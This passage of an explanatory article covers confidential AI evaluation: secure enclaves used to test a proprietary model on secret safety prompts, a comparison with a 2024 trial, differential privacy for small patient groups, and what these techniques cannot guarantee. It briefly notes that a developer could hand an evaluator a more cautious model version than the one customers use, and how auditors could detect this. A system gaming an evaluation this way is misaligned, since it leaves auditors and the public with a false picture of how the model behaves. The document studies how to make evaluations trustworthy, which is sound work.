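This matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing. The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker have little reason to conspire against a customer. In this test, the cloud company belonged to the same group as the developer from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would have seriously breached its public statements. But a stronger test would run on another company's machines, with someone else verifying the report.

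Attestation alone also does not show that customers use the same weights as those in the enclave. A developer could supply a more cautious version for the test. An auditor could look for this by sending the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that lets users themselves verify that they are interacting with a model that meets an agreed standard.

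The test used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google had described Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, which was more than a year old by the time of the test. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. Those chips would have to pass data to one another, and OpenMined has warned that the timing of the messages could reveal details of the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next goal is encrypted clusters of many chips.

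Neither AVERI nor Google published a score, so readers know that the procedure ran but not how safely the model behaved or whether the results on the secret prompts differed from those of Google's own tests. Publishing one overall failure rate would have revealed very little about the prompts.

### The 2024 trial and its running time

OpenMined had tried a similar procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. That trial used a public model and public questions as stand-ins for secret ones.

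| | 2024 trial | 2026 test by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a private model |
| Questions | Five from a public biology dataset | Unused, secret AILuminate prompts |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the enclave | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services | Google's services |
| Code | Each side could read the code; the model's design was visible | Some of Google's code stayed hidden |

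The 2026 test went further than the 2024 trial by protecting two organisations' actual confidential material, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes as the milestone the earlier trial had not reached. The 2024 arrangement was more independent in one respect, since neither Anthropic nor the institute owned the cloud or ran the verification services.

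Accounts of the 2024 trial give different running times. Trask and colleagues, who ran it, report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in place, a loose upper limit that is consistent with the measured time.

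The two sides spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on a five-question test of a public model, after each had set up its computers. *Double Blind Evals* concludes that in the later work, too, legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than the enclave's effect on computing speed. The paper expresses hope for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. A standard contract and a library of code that both sides have already approved might save more time than a faster chip.

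### Differential privacy and small groups

An enclave hides the records used in a test, but the test result can still reveal private information about someone. Suppose a hospital reports that a diagnostic model made 14 errors among 50 patients from a minority group. The next day it reports 15 errors among 51 patients. Anyone who knows which patient was added now knows that the model got that patient's diagnosis wrong.

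Differential privacy prevents this by adding calibrated random noise to each result. Take any two sets of records, D and D′, that differ by one person. A method M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every possible set of results S:

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including one person can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model had misdiagnosed a patient could be no more than 23% sure after seeing the result, however much they knew about the other patients.

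One person can change a count by at most 1, so the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution centred at zero with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 people when ε = 1. The table converts this into percentage points of an error rate, assuming the size of the group is public.

| Use of ε = 1 | Group of 10,000 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One count | 0.014 points | 2.8 points |
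| Each of 20 counts about the same people | 0.28 points | 57 points |

Relative to group size, the same amount of noise is 200 times as large for a group of 50 people as for a group of 10,000. Small groups are therefore the hardest to audit, and they are often the ones auditors worry about most.

The noise in a single count adds little uncertainty, even for the small group. If the model makes errors for 15 of 50 patients, the standard error from sampling alone is about 6.5 percentage points, and the noise raises it to about 7.1. Asking many questions is a bigger problem, because each answer reveals a little more about the same people, so the answers have to share the privacy allowance. If 20 counts split ε = 1 equally, each gets 0.05 and needs noise with a standard deviation of 28 people, which makes the count useless for a group of 50. Better methods of sharing the allowance waste less of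 it, but they do not remove the trade-off between the number of questions and the accuracy of the answers.

An auditor can respond by choosing a few questions in advance, combining similar groups or collecting records for longer. Combining groups can hide problems, because a model may treat Black women badly while its figures for all women look normal. The people in charge of the data could also accept a larger ε. Since that choice affects how much risk patients bear, patients have a fair claim to take part in it.

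### What the techniques cannot supply

An enclave processes false records the same way as true ones. A digital signature can show that a file came from a particular hospital, but not that the hospital's diagnoses are correct. Hiding data also makes mistakes harder to find. In MedPerf's brain-tumour study, for example, the organisers found labelling errors only because some hospitals shared their scans. Hospitals could reduce the risk by having a second expert label a random sample, with the enclave reporting how often the two experts agree.

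Encryption also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A secure test of how well the health-care algorithm predicted costs would have given an accurate, fully verified result even while the hospital chose healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

The organisations in these trials took part voluntarily. Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline, but they also warn that a badly drafted legal duty could put the security of models at risk. Beers and Toner argue that, because of the technology, companies can no longer treat privacy, security and trade secrets as conclusive reasons to refuse. They want legislation to require cooperation with important research. One American proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the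 National Science Foundation had approved.

A law of that kind would apply to the company being audited but not to the hospital, court or employer that holds the private data needed for the audit. These data holders may worry about leaks, which an enclave can make less likely. They may also lack staff to prepare the records or fear a lawsuit over what an audit finds, and an enclave doesn't help with either problem.
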